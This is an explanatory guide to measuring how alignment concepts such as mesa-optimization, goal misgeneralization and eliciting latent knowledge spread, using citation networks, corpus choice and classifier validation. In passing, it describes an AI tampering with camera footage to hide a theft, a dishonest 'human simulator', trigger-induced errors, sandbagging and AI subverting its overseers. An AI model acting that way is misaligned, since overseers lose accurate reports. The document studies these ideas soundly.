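# Measuring the Spread of AI Alignment Concepts with Citations and Text Mining

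## What it means for an alignment concept to spread

AI alignment is the branch of AI research concerned with systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Alignment researchers have coined many names for the ways this could happen. A coinage is a name that someone deliberately introduces for a concept. The concept's founding document is the paper, post or report that first set it out, even if it did not use the current name.

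Scientometrics, the quantitative study of scholarly activity, can be used to measure how far a new term has spread. It works mostly from the words and reference lists of publications. In *Tracing scientific influence*, Scharnhorst and Garfield (2010) attribute the field's formation to the growth of universities after the Second World War and the pressures that came with it, including the need to account for public spending.

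### Mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization and eliciting latent knowledge

Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained model is itself an optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on some explicit objective. Training searches in this way through the possible settings of a neural network. In mesa-optimization, the resulting network also runs its own search, which may have a different objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, although humans sometimes decide not to have children.

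Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues used another name for the failure in an earlier version of the paper, then adopted the term from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022). Shah and colleagues define the failure for any learning system, whereas Langosco and colleagues limited it to agents trained by reward.

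Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report information it has about things its overseers cannot see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released it as a shared online document. In their toy example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Some of its possible plans would tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. A model that correctly predicts the false footage must in some sense represent the tampering, and the problem is to train it to answer truthfully when asked about the diamond.

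### The word, the idea and the new work

Three questions about a newly coined term such as "mesa-optimization" are easy to confuse: whether the word spread, whether the idea spread under any name, and whether naming the concept caused work that would otherwise not have been done. A rising count of papers containing the word is, on its own, evidence only about the first question.

The term "mesa-optimization" has drifted from the safety concerns behind it. Within a few years researchers were using it for computations inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports evidence that transformers trained to predict sequences solve a small optimization problem as they make their predictions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the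 training data, a simple one-layer transformer learns to carry out one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. Both fit the 2019 concept at least loosely, since training produced the optimizer. But Hubinger and colleagues raised the subject because they worried that a model might optimize when nobody intended it to, and that it might optimize for the wrong objective. The 2024 proof bears on when such optimization arises, which is only part of what worried them.

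*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the original concept. Its "Mesa layer" is a network component that solves a regression problem at every step of a text. In tests with models of up to a billion parameters, it predicted text better than earlier networks of the same family. The engineers built the solver into the network, whereas Hubinger and colleagues reserved the term "mesa-optimizer" for optimizers that arise on their own during training. The paper therefore keeps only the prefix and the idea of optimization inside the network.

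An idea can also appear before its name does. Hubinger and colleagues described an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. They wrote that its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not. This is very nearly goal misgeneralization, described three years before the papers that made that name known, so a search for the name would miss it. The idea behind ELK has a longer history. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years, and they present a more precise discussion as their main contribution. Anyone measuring the spread of ELK has to decide whether to count that earlier work.

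Whether a concept led to new work depends on what research people would have done had nobody named it. They might have done the same work anyway, in which case the concept only gave it a new name. Funders have a direct interest in telling the two apart, because an organization that spends its budget on formulating a problem produces little else to judge it by, and the value of the formulation lies largely in what other people do with it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK document, openly invited others to work on the problem. It offered to answer readers' questions in enough detail that they could start doing the research themselves, and it advertised jobs. A grant for the report bought a year's head start if somebody else would have posed the same problem a year later, but it may have bought a line of research if nobody else would have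 posed it. Researchers face the same question when they decide whether to spend their time stating a new problem or working on one that others have already stated.

### Basic tools

A corpus is the set of documents in which researchers count terms. Term frequency is the number of times a term occurs in the corpus. The number of documents containing the term is usually a better measure of spread, since one author may repeat a word fifty times. When the corpus grows, as the alignment literature has, researchers need to divide either count by the size of the corpus.

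Raw frequency favours common words. A standard correction, tf-idf, gives more weight to terms that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) applies tf-idf to the titles and abstracts of AI safety papers, and the prominent terms include "robust", "agent", "adversarial" and "distribution", which are ordinary machine learning words. Such a ranking is good at describing what a literature is about, but a study of a newly coined term has to search for that term by name.

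In a citation network, each paper is a point and each reference is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. Researchers can follow the arrows that lead to a founding document to see who refers to it and from which field. Scharnhorst and Garfield did this for a 1968 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton on how credit in science accrues to those who are already famous. They found 741 citations up to June 2009 and sorted the citing papers by the discipline of their journals to trace the reception of Merton's paper beyond sociology.

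Searches go wrong in two directions, and each has its measure:

precision = retrieved documents about the concept ÷ all retrieved documents

recall = retrieved documents about the concept ÷ all documents about the concept

Suppose a corpus holds 200 papers about goal misgeneralization. A search returns 150 papers, of which 120 are about it. Precision is 120/150, or 0.80, and recall is 120/200, or 0.60. Spelling alone can lower recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misgeneralisation", and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "goal mis-generalization", so an exact search for "goal misgeneralization" finds neither. A looser search can lower precision. For example, a search for "mesa" finds every variant of mesa-optimization but also returns papers about the Mesa layer. Recall is harder to establish than precision because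 its denominator includes documents the search missed.

### Kinds of trace

The simplest trace of a concept's spread is a mention, an occurrence of its name in a text, with or without a citation. Mentions by people other than those who introduced the concept are evidence of uptake, and large studies of science rely heavily on mentions. In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) followed nearly 60,000 new terms through 38 million articles and used "new idea" and "new term" interchangeably. They stated that they did not judge whether a term properly expressed a particular idea. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) describes treating new words as signals of new ideas as one common approach to measuring novelty. The errors this introduces may do little harm across tens of thousands of terms, but in a study of a single term, a drift like that of "mesa"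 could account for much of the result.

Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, turn mentions into a score for the paper that introduced the words. If a paper introduces *n* new words, and *u*ᵢ later papers reuse word *i*, then

New Word Reuse = Σ (1 + *u*ᵢ), summed over the *n* words.

A paper that introduces two new words, one reused by 40 later papers and the other by none, scores (40 + 1) + (0 + 1) = 42. Hubinger and colleagues introduced a glossary of new terms in one paper, and this type of score would combine them. A study of mesa-optimization alone therefore needs only *u*, the number of later papers that reuse that term.

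Counts of mentions can rise without any new kind of work. For example, three recent documents mention goal misgeneralization. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, restates the definition in a sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains the term in a box and retells the coin experiment. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* briefly connects its methods to the concept, but says outright that the work was not founded on that perspective. All three use the term correctly and add to the count, but the first two pass on existing knowledge and the third reports research built on other ideas. Few papers are likely to disclose this so plainly, so a count usually cannot separate them from papers that the concept inspired. Including blogs in the corpus widens the gap between mentions and new research.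 Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) set out to explain an internet joke about mesa-optimizers to general readers, which is evidence that the word had spread but not that it had led to research.

Citations to the founding document carry more information about the idea, since the citing authors have at least connected their work with its source. Arts and colleagues found that papers reusing a new word were about 53 times likelier to cite the paper that introduced it than matched papers that did not reuse it. But citations still miss most reuse. In the preprint (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2023), only 0.85 per cent of papers reusing a new word cite the original, and 0.94 per cent of those reusing a new phrase. Those figures cover more than a century of science and include words such as "photon", whose origin nobody cites any more. Papers are less likely to cite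 the original as the years between them increase, so the share is probably much higher for alignment terms coined only a few years ago. Citations can also exaggerate influence. Arts and colleagues point to a survey of 9,000 academics in which more than half of cited papers had only minor or very minor influence on the work citing them.

The terms that appear near a word are more direct evidence of whether the idea spread with it. In the 2019 paper, mesa-optimization appears beside "inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment", whereas in *MesaNet*, "Mesa" appears beside "linear attention", "perplexity" and "conjugate gradient". Recording which words occur together can separate these uses before anyone reads the papers in full. The method also helps with broad terms. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that "AI alignment" covers many distinct concepts, and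 cites a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller in which papers on AI ethics and papers on AI safety each mostly cited others on the same subject. Two groups may therefore use the same term but exchange few ideas through it.

A concept's effect on what researchers do is the hardest trace of its spread to count, because somebody has to read the work, but it comes closest to showing whether the concept has shaped new work. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, trained it where keys were scarce, and found that it hoarded keys where they were plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this task to test a training method meant to prevent such failures. Low reward could simply mean that the agent had become incompetent, so the paper also counts the keys it carries. An agent can reach at most three chests in the test levels,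 so one carrying more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake. This measurement is useful only to someone who already distinguishes a failure of goals from a failure of capabilities, which shows that the concept shaped the experiment.

ELK has left similar traces. EleutherAI named a research project after the problem, and the project's page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, credits ARC with identifying it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally defined the problem and proved that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. The dishonest agent in their proof gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true, a failure that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 and called the human simulator. Such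 a specific dependence is hard to explain as relabelling. Somebody might still have posed the problem of honest reporting in other terms and reached a similar theorem, and neither the paper's text nor its reference list can rule that out.

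## Choosing the papers and proceedings to count in

Before counting how often a new term appears, researchers have to decide which documents to search. The three concepts above began in different places. Langosco and colleagues published their experiments on goal misgeneralization at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hubinger and colleagues posted their mesa-optimization paper to arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers released without waiting for peer review. Christiano and colleagues shared ELK as an online document. A search limited to conference proceedings would miss the mesa-optimization paper and the ELK report.

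### Sources, years and text

The research question should determine the sources. Conference proceedings suit a study of whether a concept reached mainstream machine learning, because reviewers who may have no connection with alignment had to accept the papers. Preprints show uptake sooner and include work that conferences rejected or never received. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used 102,329 papers from twelve conferences to measure how often safety and ethics researchers co-author papers. They left out arXiv because it lacks peer review, because many papers appear both there and at a conference, and because they saw no feasible way to find all the relevant preprints without distorting their network. A study of a single coined term can largely avoid the last problem by searching for the term directly, and can avoid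 double counting by merging the two versions of a paper.

The corpus should begin before the term was coined. Any match from before that date must be a different use of the word or an independent invention, so the early years can be used to test the search's precision. The corpus in Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) begins in 2020, a year after Hubinger and colleagues introduced mesa-optimization, so it can't be used for this test on that term. The last year may be incomplete. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

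Searching only titles and abstracts finds papers that emphasise the concept, while a full-text search also finds passing mentions. The choice often depends on which text is available. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University maintains a merged collection of over 280 million articles, and 51 per cent of them have no abstract, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Abstract coverage is much better for conference proceedings. Roytburg and Miller obtained abstracts for 97.7 per cent of the papers from their machine learning, ethics and security conferences, although the share was lower (94.8 per cent) at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Full text is scarcer. The free database OpenAlex offers it for 60 million of its roughly 480 million works, according to OpenAlex's *new features and usage-based pricing*. Researchers should search the same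 type of text for every year. If they search abstracts for older papers and full text for newer ones, the count will jump at the changeover even if the vocabulary in the papers stayed the same.

### The rule for what counts as alignment research

The field has no agreed boundary. ETO's Research Almanac, a public tool for tracking research trends, defines it broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use, including work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. By that definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of AI research. Silva and Oduro count only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Because this definition governs AI companies' safety frameworks, they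 wanted to know whose harms it leaves out.

The two rules are hard to compare directly because the corpora differ, but Silva and Oduro also matched 4,317 of their papers with ones that Roytburg and Miller had already classified. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's first-pass classifier put only 27 per cent in its own safety class, 31 per cent in reliability, 32 per cent in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics, it also classified 81 per cent as ethics.

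Some selection rules are especially likely to exclude papers on newly named concepts. Under ETO's definition, articles are less likely to count if their main contribution is to reframe a problem or to set questions for future research. The ELK report and much of the paper on mesa-optimization fit this description. Roytburg and Miller first discard every paper that matches none of their keywords. Their published safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "distributional shift", but not "mesa-optimization", "goal misgeneralization" or "latent knowledge", so a paper on any of these last three topics can enter their corpus only if it also uses a listed term.

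Citations can partly replace a definition. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its builder collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, then had a language model keep those it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, and its builder acknowledges a bias towards the starting papers and against anything not on arXiv. The method is also partly circular for a study of uptake, because if the starting papers include a concept's founding document, the corpus will over-represent papers that cite it and the concept will look more influential than it is.

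Any rule that restricts the corpus to alignment research will also miss uptake in other fields. A classifier would probably file *MesaNet* under general machine learning, and the count would then miss the drift in the meaning of "mesa". It is safer to search all the papers for the concept's name and label the field of each match afterwards. Researchers then need the rule only to measure the size of the alignment field, so that they can later divide the count by it.

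### arXiv, proceedings and the large databases

For most terms coined in alignment research, arXiv is the best place to start. It holds the full text of papers whether or not they later appeared at conferences, but it doesn't include work published only on websites. For example, when a reader suggested adding Distill, an online publication on machine learning, as a source, the builder of the citation-based database replied that the database seemed to contain nothing from Distill.

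Proceedings are the most reliable record of what a conference accepted, but they are scattered. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) draws on 141,710 papers in language processing and machine learning. The papers came from four collections of proceedings and bibliographic records, with the database Semantic Scholar supplying 5,051 that the others lacked. Almost all the papers had a Semantic Scholar identifier, but few from the general machine learning conferences had a DOI, the permanent identifier that many databases use to match records. Researchers who join two databases by DOI will therefore lose many papers from NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which together publish much of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety.

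The alternative is to match by title. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) pairs records from OpenAlex and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, if they have the same year, the same order of authors' surnames and titles that differ by no more than 25 per cent. The difference is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, divided by the length of the longer title. If the longer title has 50 characters, the limit is 12 edits. "Misgeneralization" has 17 letters, so a paper that added the term to its title between the preprint and the final version could easily fail to match. Title matching is therefore least reliable for papers that adopt a new term between versions, which a study of coinages most needs to match, so researchers should check unmatched papers by hand.

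Semantic Scholar covers these conferences well and supplies full text for some papers, but many of its records don't list a venue, according to *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science, Scopus, PubMed and Semantic Scholar*, a 2024 comparison of the five databases. A researcher who wants only ICML papers should get the list of titles from the proceedings and then look them up there.

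Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's subscription database, has more than 100 million journal, book and conference records and over two million preprints, according to *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*. The preprints are of little use here. Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?* explains that Scopus lists them only from 2017 and only for authors who already have peer-reviewed work in the database. Scopus doesn't link preprints to their final versions. It also records no citations to or from them, so researchers can't use it to trace citations to a founding document that exists only as a preprint.

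In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used Scopus for an early count of the field's papers. They adjusted their queries until about 90 per cent of the results fitted the topic, then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. This method favours precision and can miss relevant papers. They dropped topics such as verifiability because they could not find a query that excluded enough unrelated work, and they noted that a considerable amount of research appeared only in preprints or blogs.

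OpenAlex covers far more than Scopus and is free to download. The two nearly agree on journals. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that OpenAlex's total for those institutions' papers in leading computer science journals was 2.4 per cent below that of Scopus. OpenAlex's conference data are weaker. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* reports that many names of computer science conferences and journals were missing from OpenAlex or muddled, and the 2024 comparison found that works with no venue in OpenAlex were largely listed as conference proceedings in other databases. Filtering OpenAlex by conference name will miss such papers.

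OpenAlex's coverage of arXiv has also been uneven. Miura (2025) calculated that it lacked about 24 per cent of arXiv's computer science papers, mostly from 2007 to 2021, and suspected that the cause was arXiv's late adoption of DOIs. A gap like this creates false growth. If 100 papers a year use a term both before and after 2022, but the database lacks 24 of every 100 older papers, the yearly count rises from 76 to 100, or by about 32 per cent.

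The gap may have narrowed since then. OpenAlex (2026) announced that it had finished rebuilding its system, added 192 million works from repositories and from the DOI registration agency DataCite, and now indexed 477 million. It later reported in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that it had corrected 44 million works attributed to the wrong repository. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared journal articles in OpenAlex before and after the rebuild and found more references and slight changes in the number of publications. Because that comparison covered only journal articles, it doesn't show whether the preprint gap has narrowed. Before relying on OpenAlex, researchers can look up a few dozen known alignment preprints from 2019 to 2021 and see how many it has. They should also record the date of the copy they use, since the same query may give a different count a few months later.

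ETO's collection merges records from arXiv, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and two other sources. Under its main test, two records count as one article if they share at least two of title, abstract, references and DOI. ETO then keeps the earliest year, which suits a study of when a term appeared. Less helpfully, when the venues differ, it keeps the name that comes last alphabetically, so a paper listed under both "AAAI" (an AI conference) and "arXiv" would count as an arXiv paper.

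### An early corpus and its false decline

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) assembled an early corpus of formal and informal writing on alignment. The corpus is now mainly of historical interest, but one of its errors is instructive. They collected blogs, books, newsletters, reports, interviews and wikis, and based their main analysis on 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website for alignment researchers.

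They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Many forum posts had no abstract, so they used the opening paragraphs instead. A clustering algorithm then sorted the embeddings into five groups, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They acknowledged that the choice of five was partly subjective. Work on foundations, values and governance was mostly on the forum, whereas the more applied work on agents and tools was mostly on arXiv. A term coined in theoretical work would therefore look rarer in a corpus drawn only from arXiv than it was among alignment researchers.

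When they plotted the papers by year, the number on arXiv fell steeply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. The fall came from their sources, a 2020 bibliography that they had extended by hand, relying heavily on outdated reading lists. In such a corpus, mesa-optimization might seem to have failed to catch on after Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in 2019.

To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier on the embeddings to tell their alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. It reached an AUC of 0.75 on papers held back from training, meaning that, given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher three times out of four. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and kept papers that scored above 75 per cent. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number they started with. With these included, the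 arXiv count rose as fast as the forum's.

The age of the reading lists is enough to explain the fall, but the size of the corrected rise is less certain. An AUC of 0.75 allows many errors, and if the AI section was growing, a constant rate of false matches would also have produced a rising curve.

### Two counts of conference papers

Two projects in 2026 classified every main-conference paper at chosen venues instead of relying on reading lists. One used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 (4.2 per cent) as AI safety. The other, by Silva and Oduro, applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,182 safety papers. It covered the same three conferences and seven more: AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics and society.

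| Year | Accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers | Safety share | Safety share at ten venues (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | not covered |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.7% (2021 and 2022 together) |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.7% (2021 and 2022 together) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
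| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | not covered |

The safety share grew 25-fold in the three-conference count and 13-fold in Silva and Oduro's, but the periods differ. Over the years both cover, 2020 to 2025, the share at the three conferences grew about ninefold, less than at the ten venues. These multiples are sensitive to small errors because they start from so few papers. If five of the 26 papers labelled as safety in 2020 were not about safety, ninefold growth would become more than tenfold. The yearly shares are a better guide, and in both projects the sharpest relative rise came between 2023 and 2024.

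For the three conferences they share, the projects covered nearly the same papers (3,669 each in 2020, and 12,249 versus 12,319 in 2025). The remaining differences must therefore come mostly from the extra venues and the labelling. The ethics venues contributed only 63 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers.

Labelling instructions can greatly change how many papers are counted. Both projects sort papers into almost the same four classes (safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning), but Silva and Oduro use two passes. In the first, they instructed the model to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, which gave 3,172 safety papers. The second removed papers in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182. Without the second pass, their count would have been 45 per cent higher.

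The projects also differ on the main topic of early safety research. In the three-conference count, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them. In Silva and Oduro's count, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding how models work. Much of this difference probably comes from Silva and Oduro's rules, which classify robustness research on narrow vision models as reliability but classify research into how models represent or reason as safety, even when the models are toys.

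A topic's share of the field can also mislead when the field is growing quickly. Silva and Oduro report that agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, and they write that it almost disappeared. But they found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the percentages correspond to six papers and about eight. The topic's share fell because the number of papers on other topics at these venues grew.

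The counts for some prominent topics are tiny. The three-conference project found nine papers on control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their overseers, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a dangerous trait. Silva and Oduro found two on control and three on model organisms. These counts are weak evidence of how far either term has spread. Each paper has only one main topic, so a control paper that tests a monitoring method may be counted under monitoring. Neither project covers workshops, preprints or company reports, where much safety research appears. With only nine control papers, one wrong label changes the total by 11 per cent. For topics this small, researchers should search for the topic's name and read every match.

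### Checking a classifier by hand

A classifier's count is only as good as its labels, and the usual test is to compare them with labels that people have assigned. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles for the Research Almanac. Their classifier reached a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent. With these figures one can correct the total:

estimated true number = number accepted × precision ÷ recall

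For the Almanac's 45,000 articles, this gives 45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 41,000. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, although many individual labels are wrong. Disagreement between labellers also limits what any classifier could achieve here. When colleagues independently relabelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed only 75 per cent of the time.

The correction works only if the test papers resemble the corpus. ETO chose test articles that were potentially related to safety, some of them from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. Precision usually falls when relevant papers are rarer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test papers are about safety, and that a classifier accepts 160 of these and 40 of the others. Its precision is 160/200, or 0.80. In a corpus of 100,000 papers, of which 2,000 are about safety, a classifier with the same error rates would accept 1,600 of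 those and 4,900 of the others, and its precision would be about 0.25.

Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword filter on 225 papers. It caught 90.67 per cent of the safety papers, but they had drawn those papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, which probably raised that figure. It also wrongly accepted 41.3 per cent of the papers that were not about safety. In the main run, however, it accepted only 13 per cent of all NeurIPS papers, so the non-safety papers in the test were probably unrepresentative too. Comparing a filter's false-positive rate with the share of the corpus it accepts is a quick way to spot such problems.

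They then used a language model to remove the false matches and checked 120 of its decisions by hand. Two annotators agreed with it on 109 and 113 of them, and with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report the last figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111/120 is itself 0.925, so this appears to be plain agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

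The correction for chance agreement can be large when most papers receive the same label. Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on samples of their papers. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first pass, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46, because both models labelled most papers yes and would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance.

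One of the two researchers then labelled the cases where the models disagreed. In the first pass, the researcher agreed with the main model in only 12 of 30 such cases. In the other 18, the main model had kept a paper it should have dropped. These labels show that the main model errs toward keeping papers, but not how often it errs, because nobody labelled the papers on which the models agreed. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that they would have missed any error that both models made.

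A sounder check is to sample both the papers the classifier accepted and those it rejected. Two people should label them without seeing the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier accepts 2,000 of 50,000 papers. Of 200 accepted papers chosen at random, 170 are about safety, so precision is 0.85 and about 1,700 of the accepted papers are about safety. Of 600 rejected papers, three are about safety, which suggests that the classifier missed about 240 among the 48,000 it rejected. Recall is then 1,700/1,940, or 0.88. Because this estimate relies on only three papers, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 700, which puts recall between 0.71 and 0.97.

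Narrowing that range requires reading more rejected papers, which is most of the work of validation. The sample should also be large enough to estimate errors separately for early and late years, because a classifier that misses more of the older papers will show growth that did not happen.

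## Counting forum posts, shared documents and laboratory web pages

Even a perfect classifier can't find a document missing from the corpus. Much alignment research first appears on forums, in shared documents and on laboratories' websites, which citation databases cover poorly. A study may therefore lack a concept's founding document or give it the wrong date. It may also miss the first people to take up the idea if they did so in comments. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) illustrates all these problems.

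### The release of the ELK report

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report on its website and linked to it as a Google document. ARC invited comments on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, a broader discussion site where many alignment researchers post. Christiano and colleagues call the document a "post" in their first sentence and a "report" soon after. A Google document can change after release, so anyone studying its wording should save a dated copy.

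Some of the early uptake of ELK was informal. ARC ran a contest for proposed solutions, and two LessWrong posts from 2022 are titled "Prizes for ELK proposals" and "ELK prize results". *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an Astral Codex Ten newsletter article for general readers, describes ELK as a "technical report / contest / paradigm". Someone could read the report, enter the contest and argue about the results without producing anything that a citation database would record. Contest entries are evidence of uptake, although the prize money may explain some of them.

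### How later papers credit the report

Papers cite the report inconsistently. Friedl and colleagues give the year as 2021 and include the subtitle and the full address of the Google document. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the year as 2022, omits the subtitle, prints "Technical report" three times and cuts the address short. Software that matches references by title, year and address could easily treat these as two works and split the citations between them.

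A wrong year also distorts the measured speed of uptake. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) came out in December 2022, a year after the report. A database that dates the report to 2022 would put both in the same year.

Sometimes the credit goes to a later paper instead. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could still recover the right answer. They state that Christiano and colleagues introduced ELK. But *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) credits Mallen and colleagues with introducing the problem and omits Christiano and colleagues' ARC report from its reference list. It also credits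 Mallen and colleagues with contrast-consistent search, a probing method that Burns and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a paper on how a video model works, has a section headed "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" and cites Burns and colleagues for the field's aims.

The definition of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) narrowed over time. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to train a model to report what it knows. Mallen and colleagues define ELK as finding patterns in a network's activity that track the truth, and *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* uses nearly the same definition. The later definition is not wrong, since Christiano and colleagues considered the two approaches extremely closely related, but a reader who knows ELK only from the later papers could mistake one approach for the whole problem.

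Four other papers from 2026 do credit the report: Friedl and colleagues, Finke and colleagues, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) and *Split Personality Training* (2026). Six papers chosen by hand can't establish a rate, but a study that only followed citations to the report could miss the two that credit later work instead. A mention without a reference to the founding document, as in *MechELK*, is a hidden citation. Distinctive vocabulary can help find such papers. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes two terms from the report, "human simulator" and "direct translator", the second of which means a model that answers honestly from what it knows.

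### Work on the problem under other names

Burns and colleagues called their task "discovering latent knowledge", and the word "eliciting" appears in neither their title nor their abstract. Their method uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It searches the model's internal activity for a direction that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to one, without using labels for the correct answers. They aimed to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false, which is close to ARC's aim, and Mallen and colleagues later tested the method as an approach to ELK. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also doesn't use ARC's term in its title, but it cites the ARC report.

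In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, then tried to extract the word. The title uses ARC's phrase, but the abstract refers to "hidden knowledge" and "secret knowledge". Later that year, a paper with the same two first authors was titled *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*. A title search for "latent knowledge" would find only the earlier paper, which an abstract search would miss.

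Finke and colleagues discuss five later works under the heading of ELK, which allows a small test of how much a title search would miss. Only the work by Mallen and colleagues has "latent knowledge" in its title, so a title search for that phrase would have a recall of 1/5, or 0.20, on this list. Two of the other titles refer to secret knowledge, one to honesty and lie detection, and one to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The work on lie detection is a post on a blog run by the AI company Anthropic, so a corpus limited to arXiv would miss it whatever the search term. The list reflects Finke and colleagues' view of what belongs to ELK, and the researchers they cite might define it differently.

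### Links, votes and tags on LessWrong

The most direct way to measure uptake on a forum is to search the full text of its posts and comments. A search for "eliciting latent knowledge" should include the abbreviation ELK, since regular readers are unlikely to spell it out each time. Full-text search counts a mention in a joke the same as one in a research proposal. Counting posts and comments separately reduces this problem slightly, but reading a sample of each is more effective.

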